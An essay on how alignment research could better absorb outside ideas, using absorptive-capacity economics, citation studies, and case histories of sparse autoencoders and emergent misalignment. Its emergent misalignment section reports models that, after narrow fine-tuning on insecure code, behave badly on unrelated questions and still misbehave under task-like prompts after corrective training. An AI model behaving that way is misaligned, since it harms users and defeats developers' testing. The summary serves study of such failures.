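# Building a research field's capacity to absorb future alignment insights

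## What absorptive capacity is and whether the idea fits a research field

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Some train models on human judgements of the models' answers. Others study the inner workings of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs, build tests to catch models that deceive their users, or work on the theory of what it would mean for a machine to have the right goals. The field is young and has always borrowed from other fields, above all machine learning but also statistics, economics and philosophy. Some of what it needs may yet come from another discipline, from an AI company working on a different problem, or from AI systems that do research themselves. An alignment insight is a new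 idea, method or finding that would help align AI systems if people recognised, understood and applied it.

Economists and management scholars have studied the same difficulty in companies for decades, under the name absorptive capacity. The standard definition, from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), is a firm's ability to see the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to "commercial ends". Without the commercial aim, the definition describes three stages. Recognition means seeing that an idea matters, assimilation means understanding it well enough to build on it, and use means applying it.

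The phrase "absorptive capacity" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Leahy and Neary (2007) point out in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* that in development economics it stood for the idea that the faster a country invests, the less each new investment yields. Funders use it in much this sense when they ask whether a field has the supervisors, projects and organisations to spend another grant well. A field that can absorb more money may still have little ability to absorb ideas. For example, it could easily increase its spending by hiring fifty more people with the same training as the last fifty, but it would understand topology no better than before.

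### Why people need to know something already

Cohen and Levinthal base their account on the psychology of memory. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already hold, so someone with many relevant concepts learns faster and can do more with what they learn. Cohen and Levinthal call this stock of concepts prior related knowledge. It ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to the latest results in a neighbouring science. As an example, they cite Anderson, Farrell and Sauers (1984), who compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they already understood what the programming concepts meant.

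Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think that practice teaches people how to learn. William Estes thought that experienced learners may have less left to learn. The difference matters for planning training, since on Estes's view a course in linear algebra would prepare a researcher better than a course in how to learn. On either view, prior knowledge matters before anyone tries to master an idea, because people cannot judge the value of a result they cannot follow.

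Brief exposure to a subject does not build absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal cite Harry Harlow, who concluded that learners who stop practising one type of problem before they have reliably mastered it carry little over to the next. They also point to Japanese companies that moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. By this reasoning, a one-day workshop on game theory would teach alignment researchers to recognise the terms but little more.

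Absorbing new ideas takes both deep and varied knowledge. When nobody knows which subject the next useful idea will come from, a person with a varied background is more likely to know something that connects with it. But no one has time to learn ten subjects deeply, so much of the variety has to come from different people knowing different subjects, and those people have to be able to talk to each other.

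### From one mind to a group

An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its members can absorb, because an idea that someone meets at the edge of the organisation has to reach whoever can use it. That takes a shared language, and it helps if people know who knows what, both inside the organisation and outside it.

However, people who all have the same specialised vocabulary and expertise communicate quickly among themselves but become less able to take in ideas from elsewhere. In the extreme case, they develop "not-invented-here" syndrome and resist outside ideas. Katz and Allen studied 50 research and development teams and found that the longer a team had been together, the less it communicated with outsiders and other teams. Cohen and Levinthal recommend partial overlap, with enough common knowledge to communicate and a good deal that is not shared. They give no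 figure for how much common knowledge is enough, and it is hard to see how they could. Alignment research has its own forums and jargon, so it has reason to take the warning seriously.

Some organisations rely on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues. Gatekeepers matter most when the group's expertise is far from that of the outsiders it wants to learn from. When the two are close, colleagues can read the outside work themselves and a gatekeeper only saves them time. But colleagues need some background of their own to understand the translation, so one brilliant reader of neuroscience cannot make a team of programmers absorb neuroscience. A single gatekeeper also works poorly when a field changes fast and nobody can tell which part of the organisation could use a given piece of news. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal prefer to expose a broad range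 of people to outside work. AI probably fits this description of rapid and uncertain change as well as any research area.

They think hiring can supply only part of the capacity an organisation lacks. To connect outside knowledge with the work at hand, a newcomer needs a lot of local, unwritten knowledge: what the organisation's problems are, how it does things, and whom to ask. Lee and Allen found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated, especially among those who worked on products and processes.

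All this makes absorptive capacity cumulative, which leads Cohen and Levinthal to their most worrying idea, lockout. A group is locked out when it has stopped investing in an area and can no longer tell what it is missing there. People without the relevant knowledge don't understand the early signs that an area is becoming important, so they never revise their low opinion of it. Getting back in also becomes harder over time, because each round of learning builds on the one before. Even a group that finally notices the area's importance may correctly conclude that catching up is no longer worth the effort.

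The decision to drop the area may have been sensible at the time and look like a mistake only in retrospect. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to value absorptive capacity properly. They illustrate this with the chemical company Monsanto, whose exit from a method of making silicon Robert Reich feared was irreversible, and with the makers of electromechanical calculators, a number of whom left the industry when electronics arrived. The reasoning is persuasive, but their statistical test does not cover lockout, so we can't tell from their data how often it happens or how long it lasts.

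### The model, and why difficulty raises the value of doing research

Cohen and Levinthal had put the economics into a formal model in 1989. Leahy and Neary restate it compactly. A firm's costs fall as its usable knowledge grows, and its usable knowledge is

x + β · γ(x, δ) · X

Here x is the firm's own research and X is the research that other firms do. Absorptive capacity is γ, the share of the others' research that the firm can use. It rises with x and falls with δ, the difficulty of learning. The constant β is the value of a unit of usable outside research relative to a unit of the firm's own. These letters are Leahy and Neary's. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) explains that in the original, β stands for the features of outside knowledge that make a firm's own research more or less critical to absorbing it. In Cohen and Levinthal's fuller version, knowledge also comes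 from universities and government laboratories, and the firm can use the same share γ of it.

The firm's own research, x, appears twice because it adds to knowledge in two ways. One more unit of it adds one unit of knowledge directly and also lets the firm use more of what everyone else has found. This second gain equals β times X times the increase in γ, and it is larger when there is more outside knowledge. It is the capacity by-product, meaning the absorptive capacity that researchers gain by doing direct research (work meant to produce a result).

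The difficulty of learning affects the last factor, the share of outside knowledge a firm absorbs. If the knowledge is so simple that anyone can pick it up, a firm absorbs nearly all of it whether or not it does its own research. If only people who have worked on similar problems can follow it, an unprepared firm absorbs very little, and each bit of preparation makes a noticeable difference. Cohen and Levinthal therefore assume that harder learning lowers the share a firm absorbs but increases how much its own research raises that share. Economists had mostly thought that a firm does less research when its findings leak to rivals. The assumption leads Cohen and Levinthal to the unusual conclusion that rivals' leaks are also a reason to do more, because only a firm that does research can profit from them.

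Leahy and Neary object that greater difficulty in absorbing ideas cannot keep raising the value of a firm's own research. Difficulty, δ, runs from 0, where absorption takes no effort, to 1, where it is impossible. When absorption is impossible, no amount of own research helps, so the bonus must start to shrink before δ reaches 1. They work through a variant by Kamien and Zang in which, when two firms do equal amounts of research, the bonus is β · δ · (1 − δ). This is zero at both extremes and peaks at a quarter of β when δ is 1/2. The objection seems right, and it matters for a field waiting for ideas far from its own work. Ordinary alignment research should help people absorb moderately foreign ideas, but it may do almost nothing for ideas that are nearly impossible to follow given what they already know.

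### What the evidence shows

If learning takes research, firms should do more research where the useful outside knowledge is hard to learn. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on American manufacturing, with data on 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They took each unit's research spending as a percentage of its sales from 1975 to 1977 from Federal Trade Commission records. They also used a survey by Richard Levin and colleagues, in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven sciences were to progress in their line of business. Four of the sciences were basic (biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics) and seven were applied. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that basic science is harder for a firm to absorb, because nobody produces it with the firm's needs in mind.

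Research spending was higher where basic science was more relevant. Each additional point of relevance for a basic science went with extra research spending of about 0.19 percent of sales (a coefficient of 0.189), while the coefficient for applied science was −0.080. The difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. These two coefficients come from a method that left out units that did no research, but the difference held up under all three estimation methods. The ranking of outside sources was largely as Cohen and Levinthal had predicted. The importance of universities as a source of knowledge went with the most research spending, followed by that of government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though some of the differences between them were too small to be sure of. Computer science, the part of the data closest to AI, was the exception among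 the applied fields, with a coefficient close to those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because a fast-moving field takes more people to keep up with, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result, so it deserves less credit than a prediction.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea indirectly. They had no measure of how hard anything was to learn or how much any firm learned, so they inferred both from what firms spent on research. Their result is consistent with firms doing research in order to learn, but it does not show that the firms learned anything. Managers who mistakenly believed the theory would have produced the same spending pattern.

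Causality may also run the other way. Statistical studies usually find that a firm's own research and its rivals' research reinforce each other, but *R&D/Returns Causality* raises the question of what a firm that does half of its industry's research can learn from rivals that each do a twentieth. One possible answer is that some firms are abler, so they get more out of each dollar of research and spend more for that reason. If research builds the ability to learn, funding more of it will help, but if able groups merely do more research, a funder should look for able groups instead.

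*The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) tested the idea more directly by pooling 241 studies from the following three decades. Absorptive capacity had an average correlation with innovation of 0.135 in studies that measured it from company records, usually as research spending relative to sales, and 0.476 in studies that surveyed managers about their firm's abilities. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in innovation between firms that absorptive capacity accounts for, about 2 percent and 23 percent. Its correlation with knowledge transfer, meaning how much firms took in from other organisations, was 0.394. There was no sign that absorptive capacity raises profits directly, and any effect it has on them appears to come through innovation and knowledge transfer.

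Whether the effect looks large or small depends on the kind of study, because the two kinds measure different things. In the few survey studies that also recorded research spending, survey scores and spending correlated at only 0.185. Zou and colleagues suggest that spending misses most of what the concept covers. Surveys may overstate the correlation with innovation, though, because a manager who thinks well of the firm may rate both its learning and its innovation highly. Among studies that used company records and followed firms over time, that correlation dropped to 0.041. The true figure probably lies between the extremes, so 0.476 is not a safe figure to plan around.

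The results from company records may be weak because research spending measures effort. It doesn't directly measure what a firm already knows or how well knowledge moves around inside it, and those may matter more. In 22 of the survey studies, Zou and colleagues found that absorptive capacity was more closely linked to innovation when firms scored higher on trust and shared identity among their staff. This hints at the same explanation, though the analysis didn't control for other factors. If this explanation is right, a field's budget is a poor guide to its readiness to absorb new insights.

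Two further results bear on alignment. Zou and colleagues found a weaker link between absorptive capacity and innovation when the innovation was radical, which is the kind an alignment field would most want to absorb. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The gap was 0.167 before any adjustment and 0.113 after adjusting for how each study measured capacity. In their fullest analyses, which included far fewer studies, it was about 0.06 and no longer statistically significant. They also found that older firms had slightly less absorptive capacity (a correlation of −0.040). If firms only accumulated knowledge as they aged, older firms should have more capacity, so it seems that they also accumulate habits that get in the way.

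Researchers have long complained about the inconsistent measurement. *Absorptive Capacity* (Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, 2003) observed that studies of the concept were growing faster than knowledge about it. Researchers tended to pick the few supposed causes they had data on, so two studies of "absorptive capacity" could have little in common. Most also treated the firm in isolation. *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024) noted that the literature had still largely overlooked the knowledge environment around a firm, and the environment matters a great deal when the concept is applied to a research field.

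### From a firm to a field

Researchers have already applied the idea beyond firms. Van den Bosch and colleagues list industries, regions, nations and groups of nations among the levels where it can apply. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, in *Mapping the two faces of R&D* (2004), found in data on industries in twelve rich countries that research matters both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leader. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), describe something close to lockout on a national scale. A country with too few skilled people cannot use new knowledge, has little reason to train more of them, and loses the ones it has to places where others like them already work. None of this work is about research fields, but it shows that the idea can apply to groups without a chief executive.

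A firm's manager can send engineers to the factory for two years, or keep a small team on a subject that earns nothing at present. In a research field, control is divided among funders, laboratory heads and editors, so one might expect everyone to wait for somebody else to do the hard learning. *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. Each person divides their time between their own research, which has a fixed payoff, and learning from others, which has a higher payoff the more research the others do. If learning from others takes no preparation, people free-ride until it yields no more than their own research would, and the group ends up no better off than if nobody had shared anything.

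People do more research when they can absorb others' findings only in proportion to the research they do themselves. Suppose each of eleven researchers would gain 1 by spending all their time on their own research, and 0.64 from any one full-time researcher by spending all of it learning. If learning didn't require doing research of one's own, the formulas in Denrell and colleagues' proofs imply that each person would spend about 16 percent of their time on research and gain 1. With that requirement, each spends 62.5 percent and gains 1.56. A planner who set everyone's time for the common good could raise that only to about 1.65. The requirement makes the group better off because nobody can rely entirely on others' research. Denrell and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why academia, where people share nearly everything, still produces research.

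So a field can do without a manager in one respect. But the model is about how much people learn, and its researchers are all alike and all study the same thing, so it can't show what happens when everyone works on the same area and neglects others. A good manager in a firm keeps someone on the neglected subject, but in a field nobody in particular has that job. A field's many groups decide separately, which should make it rarer for all of them to abandon an area at once. But they read the same papers and apply to the same funders, and no one may notice when the last group leaves.

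The lack of a profit measure is a more serious problem. In the 1989 model, firms choose research to maximise profit, and without profit there is no reason to suppose that a field does anything like the right amount. Cohen and Levinthal also expect organisations with modest absorptive capacity to be reactive, looking for new ideas only when they fail by some standard such as profit or market share. A firm that misses an important idea eventually sees its sales fall, but an alignment field may get no such signal, because a model can pass every existing test and still have the flaw that the missed idea would have exposed. The field therefore has to look for ideas before anything forces it to, which, in Cohen and Levinthal's account, organisations with low capacity tend not to do.

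A research field also has a less clear boundary than a company, whose payroll shows who belongs to it. An interpretability researcher at an AI company belongs to alignment, to machine learning and to the company, and a new training method that two of those communities know well may be news to the third. We should therefore ask about a particular group and a particular body of knowledge, such as whether the people who design safety tests could use a new result in statistics. A single measure of the whole field's absorptive capacity makes little sense. The unclear boundary also has a benefit, because people who belong to two communities can serve as gatekeepers without anyone appointing them.

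Competition is weaker in at least part of a research field than in an industry, which favours the field. Grünfeld showed that when two firms compete for the same customers, strong absorption effects can lead both to cut their research, because each firm's ability to learn discourages its rival from producing useful findings. This reasoning applies when one firm's gain is the other's loss, but a university group loses no sales when another group understands its paper. AI companies do compete, so the problem may well return for findings that also improve their products.

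The parts of the theory about people and groups apply best to a research field. Prior related knowledge, depth of practice, the tension between a common language and varied expertise, and gatekeepers' need for informed listeners all come from how people learn and talk, whoever employs them (AI systems that learn on the field's behalf are another matter). Lockout remains a danger to particular groups, and to the whole field in subjects that only a few groups pursue. The assumption of a profit-maximising firm does not apply, nor does the use of spending to measure capacity, which was a poor measure even for companies. The correlations that Zou and colleagues pooled describe firms, so they are not an estimate of what a field would gain.

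Another of Cohen and Levinthal's conclusions applies to research fields, and it may be the most useful one for a funder. Firms develop absorptive capacity as a by-product of ordinary work only when the outside knowledge is closely related to that work. Otherwise they have to build it deliberately, and they tend not to. The investment may not occur to them, and if it does, they are reluctant to take skilled people off current work for a benefit that nobody can see yet. An alignment group under pressure to publish is in much the same position, however its funder divides the budget.

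## Finding where useful ideas get lost

A funder who wants to build absorptive capacity needs to know whether the field is failing at recognition, assimilation or use, because each failure needs a different remedy. A statistics course, for example, won't get a company to adopt an idea. The simplest way to find where the field is failing is to take past insights and record which of these stages each one reached and when.

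### An audit of past insights

For each insight, the audit records when someone first published it, when an independent group first replicated it, and when a developer first used it to train or test a deployed model (one that customers or the public can use). The gap between publication and replication covers recognition and assimilation, since nobody can replicate a result without noticing and understanding it, and the gap between replication and deployment covers use. If the first gap is long, a fourth date is worth adding, when an alignment researcher first wrote that the idea mattered for alignment. A late mention points to a problem with recognition, while an early mention followed by a late replication points to a problem with assimilation.

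The auditor should settle on a rule for choosing the insights, perhaps thirty of them, before looking at any dates, to avoid favoring famous delays. Two people should date every insight separately and compare their answers. Insights that have not reached a stage should stay in the sample, because dropping them would make the field look faster than it is. If someone published an idea in 2020 and no developer had used it by the end of 2026, its delay is at least six years. The statistics that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends will handle these cases. The auditor can then see which gap is usually longer, and whether ideas from other disciplines get stuck at a different point from ideas that began in alignment or at AI companies.

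The dates have to be separate because recognition by researchers is a poor predictor of use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition in 852,919 papers, using citations in other papers and, separately, citations in patents. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.09.

### How late science tends to be

Other sciences give some idea of what to expect. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) studies papers that attract little attention for years and then suddenly a lot. Earlier researchers had used arbitrary cut-offs to define these "sleeping beauties", often studied small samples, and concluded that they were rare. Ke and colleagues devised a score with no cut-offs and applied it to 22 million papers published over more than a century.

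The score starts from a straight line between a paper's citations in its first year and its citations in its best year, t_m. For each year t up to then, it takes the height of the line, ℓ_t, subtracts the citations the paper really got, c_t, and divides by c_t (or by 1 if there were none). The sum is the score:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), from t = 0 to t = t_m

A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations until year 10, when it gets 20, scores 90. If those first 20 citations come in year 20 instead, it scores 190.

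The scores for delayed recognition ran continuously, with no natural cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The fifteen highest-scoring papers waited between 46 and 101 years before their citations took off. They include the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, so even a famous scientist's work can be overlooked for decades. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 percent got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. For example, network scientists ignored a 1977 anthropology paper about one small social network for some thirty years, then adopted its data as a standard test for their methods. Very late recognition seems to happen largely when a different community discovers that it needs the idea, as alignment researchers would if they took up an idea from another field.

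Some late recognition is probably luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulated scientists who choose their citations at random, and one simulated paper's citations took off only after ten years. But simple chance does not explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in order of time, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, while a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

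Papers with unusual ideas tend to take longer to become highly cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they took into account how far apart the journals were. Only 11 percent of articles were novel. Those in the top 1 percent of their field for novelty had 40 percent higher odds of being among the 1 percent most cited papers of their field and year. But they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in the first three years, and overtook them only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, and their extra chance of becoming highly cited came from other fields, not necessarily from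 their own.

A funder who judges alignment projects by two or three years of citations will therefore tend to undervalue the unusual ones. How much this matters depends on whether citations reflect value. Wang and colleagues also used a crude measure of novelty, based on the mix of journals an article cites. An article can cite an unusual mix and contain nothing new.

New ideas also seem more likely to get lost in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that when too many papers are published, overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and new ideas compete too fast for any of them to build a following. In their model, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000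 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000, so the ranking changes less in the larger field. The share of new papers that disrupt earlier work (roughly, later papers cite them without also citing what they built on) falls from 49 percent to 13 percent.

The papers that still reach the top in large fields do so quickly. Chu and Evans estimated a median of nine years to enter the most cited 0.1 percent in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Together with the finding that novel papers start slowly, this suggests that large fields are especially bad at picking up unusual ideas, though neither study tested this. Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes, but field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time. Alignment produces far fewer than 100,000 papers a year, but its researchers read machine learning papers,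 and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data. Funding many more papers may make the field worse at noticing the good ones.

### Sparse coding, a slow case

In June 1996, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* offered an explanation of why some cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field wrote a program that learned a set of small patterns from photographs of nature. The program had to rebuild any patch of a photograph by adding patterns together, and it was penalized for using many at once. Most of the 192 patterns it learned looked like the edges that the brain cells respond to. The method is known as sparse coding, or dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the set of patterns.

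People who study the insides of language models have a similar problem, because a single artificial neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If only a few concepts are active at a time, sparse coding should be able to separate them.

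Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this in September 2023. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the features' strengths. A larger α penalizes the use of many features more heavily. In an automated test of how well a language model could describe each feature, the features scored far better than single neurons and several older methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the model's last layer. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published similar results on October 4.

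Olshausen and Field had used almost the same formula in 1996. They also minimised squared error plus a penalty, and a sum of absolute values was one of the three penalties they tried. The method then took 27 years to get from neuroscience to language model research.

That figure is misleading, because other researchers kept using and improving sparse coding. *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders for images to papers from 2011 and 2014. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language program. In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied it to BERT, an early language model with the transformer design that later chatbots share, in *Transformer visualization via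 dictionary learning*. One of their features detected when "left" was used as a verb, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.5 out of 100, compared with 96.3 for a copy of BERT trained for the task.

Alignment researchers took up dictionary learning only after Anthropic researchers studied superposition in toy networks in September 2022 and suggested it as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, then made artificial data from features they had chosen and tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find them. To their slight surprise it did, and they published the unfinished results quickly so that others could build on them. Several people replicated parts of the work, and some of them went on to write the September 2023 paper. In the blog post announcing it, *Sparse autoencoders find highly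 interpretable directions*, they put the effort at four months for three main researchers. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an interim report, thanks two organisations for donated computing and model credits.

The length of the delay depends on how the auditor words the insight. It dates from 1996 if worded as "sparse coding finds the structure in natural signals", but from 2021 if worded as "sparse coding finds readable features inside a transformer". Alignment researchers started work on the 2021 version between 18 months and two and a half years after it appeared. Only this shorter delay can count against the field, because transformers did not exist before 2017 and there was barely an alignment field in 1996. An auditor should therefore write each insight down in one sentence before dating it, and record both when it first appeared and when it first became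 usable.

Most of the shorter delay seems to have been at the recognition stage, since a few people needed only months once they had a reason to try. Use is harder to date, because studying a commercial model is different from changing how a company trains or tests it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) dates the closest example, Anthropic's study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, to May 2024.

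### Emergent misalignment, a fast case

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models given further training on a narrow task, writing code with security holes, began to behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which anyone can download. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

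Other groups followed within months. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to study with little compute. That same month, researchers at OpenAI traced it to features inside GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, so an idea that had spread slowly helped researchers study one that was spreading quickly. In July, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributed the effect to narrow training eroding the alignment from earlier training.

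*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the original training on four families of models, using Betley's data and his eight test questions, and alignment fell in all four. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the obvious remedy of training the damaged model on good behaviour afterwards. After 10,000 such examples, a version of GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the eight questions. But it still misbehaved substantially on two of them when its instructions resembled the original coding task, which a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed.

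Researchers still do not fully understand the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., June 2026) examined why it varies so much from one question to the next, and found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Replication took about four months at most, but assimilation was still going on sixteen months after the discovery.

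Betley's experiments involved copies of a commercial model, but they don't count as use because they were research on the model, not a developer's own testing. Companies seldom announce when they add a finding to their tests, so an auditor would have to ask them.

### What made the difference

Shared code does not explain why uptake differed between these cases, though it is the usual explanation for fast uptake. Olshausen and Field put their neuroscience program and photographs online in 1996, but a reader had to see that a photograph and the inside of a language model pose the same problem. Betley's data came with a question that alignment researchers were already asking, and they could use it that afternoon by training a model on the file, asking it eight questions and scoring the answers.

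What researchers already knew probably explains much of this. Alignment researchers in 2025 knew what further training meant and what a misaligned answer looked like. Few had a background in sparse coding, and even those who took it up had missed related work. When a reader of their blog post listed seven papers on related ways of making networks sparse, one of the researchers replied that they had seen almost none of them, which suggested "a big hole in my knowledge". The researcher had searched the literature, but only for work that resembled their own method.

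The sparse coding researchers also had to wait for a way to tell whether they were succeeding. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and reading thousands of features by hand is slow. In 2023 OpenAI researchers published an automated method that uses one language model to describe a neuron in another and then scores the description. Cunningham and colleagues used this method on their features. Researchers studying emergent misalignment had a scoring method from the start.

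Two cases cannot show which of these mattered most, because the cases differ in several ways. One insight is a method and the other is a surprising fact, and alarming facts about commercial products may spread fast regardless of preparation. The field was also far larger in 2025. Both cases were chosen because they are extreme, so they don't show the typical delay. An audit of thirty insights could at least compare methods from the same few years that began at different distances from alignment.

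### What the audit will miss

The sample will not include insights that nobody has ever noticed. An auditor can measure only delays that have ended, or at least that someone now cares about. The missing cases could be numerous. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) restates an earlier finding by the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan that, for papers in a deep sleep, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Even the 22 million papers that Ke and colleagues studied had all received at least one citation. An audit can therefore show where surviving ideas were held up, but not what fraction of good ideas survive.

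Citations are also a poor sign that anyone understood or used an idea. Chu and Evans note that authors cite famous papers as badges, to show readers what kind of work they are reading. Scientists also use ideas without citing their source, as they did with Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data. The paper is one of the top sleeping beauties, and the citation measure dates its awakening to 2002, yet Olshausen and Field were already treating the technique as the standard method to beat in 1996. This is a good reason to date replications and applications by reading the work, even though counting citations is easier.

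Some ideas are neglected for good reason. About 1 percent of all papers become big hits by definition, so 40 percent higher odds still give a highly novel paper only a roughly 1.4 percent chance. In alignment, Bricken and colleagues hoped to train networks without superposition. They spent a significant amount of time on this and managed to remove superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things, and they concluded that the approach could not work for language models. It would be a mistake for an audit to count this as a lost insight, because the researchers had good reason to drop the idea. The auditor needs to record the ideas that researchers tested and rightly dropped as well as the ones they should have picked up sooner, because a field could eliminate all its delays by pursuing every idea.

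### A blind sorting test

A funder could test whether today's researchers can tell the two kinds of idea apart. The design here is only a proposal and has produced no results.

The organisers collect twenty pairs of old papers. In each pair, one paper turned out to be useful after years of neglect, while the other looked just as promising but its idea failed when people later tested it. A paper that nobody followed up doesn't count as a failure, since nobody knows whether its idea works. Both papers should come from the same discipline and period, and have similar journals and early citation counts. The organisers remove names and dates and replace vocabulary that would give the answer away. Participants then say which paper deserves a month of a colleague's time, how sure they are, and why.

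Someone who guesses will get ten pairs right on average, and fifteen or more only about 2 percent of the time. Comparing groups would be more informative than ranking individuals. If researchers who know some neuroscience do better than their colleagues on the neuroscience pairs, but no better on the rest, that would be direct evidence that prior related knowledge helps people recognise good ideas. Cohen and Levinthal could only infer this from what companies spent. The test measures only recognition, and someone who does well may still be unable to build on the papers they pick.

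Knowing which ideas succeeded would spoil the test. Anyone who has used a sparse autoencoder will recognise Olshausen and Field, however well the organisers disguise the paper, and their answer will show only that they remember it. Participants should say after each pair whether they recognised either paper or its method, so that the organisers can exclude those answers. Participants who have never seen the papers may still find the successful ideas more sensible, because they were trained in a field that those ideas helped shape. The people who prepare the pairs may also describe the successful ideas slightly more persuasively, so someone who does not know the outcomes should do the rewriting. Even with these precautions, a good score is best read as an upper limit on how well researchers would judge ideas that are new today.

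The only way to solve this problem completely is to use papers whose outcome nobody knows yet. Researchers could judge a set of recent papers from other disciplines now, and the organisers could seal the answers and score them later. Given the delays that Wang and colleagues found, the organisers should wait at least four years, and preferably nine.

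## Training people for ideas that do not exist yet

If prior related knowledge determines which new ideas researchers can recognise and understand, training people is the most direct way to build absorptive capacity. But training competes for money with computing power, offices and equipment. The strongest evidence on how much people matter compared with these resources comes from universities in Nazi Germany.

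### When universities lost people and buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how losing scientists and losing facilities affected science departments in Germany and Austria. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed laboratories and libraries during the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a department and the average), and output stayed down. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

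An ordinary comparison of strong and weak departments could not have shown this, because good scientists move to departments that are already doing well and then attract money for equipment. The dismissals and the bombs came from outside the departments and affected neighbouring ones very differently. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians, about 10 percent of its chemists and none of its physicists. Universities were never official targets, and bombers aimed so badly that chance largely determined which buildings in a city they hit.

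The data, described in an earlier draft with the same title (Waldinger 2012), cover 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Waldinger counted the articles that each department's members published in leading journals, then compared each one with its own past and with departments that had lost less. The average department had about ten scientists, so a 10 percent loss means one person. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, even though they had as many staff as the others by then.

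The best scientists mattered far more than average ones. Losing someone in the top 5 percent lowered a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. The department hired weaker scientists afterwards and was still doing so in 1980, but the colleagues left behind did not become less productive. Before 1933, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born had used his influence to hire James Franck. The government dismissed Born and Franck in the same year. Departments that lost scientists also produced weaker PhD students, and German universities often hired their own graduates.

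This suggests that much of a leading researcher's value to a field comes from the people they attract and train. A field whose best researchers have no time to teach may therefore be losing much of that value, though the loss won't show in its publication record for years.

The comparison probably understates how much buildings mattered. Waldinger's first measurement after the bombing is from 1950, when universities had been rebuilding for several years, and the damage records contain errors. After correcting for the errors, the estimated effect of losing 10 percent of a department's buildings is 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961, though the departments had recovered by 1970.

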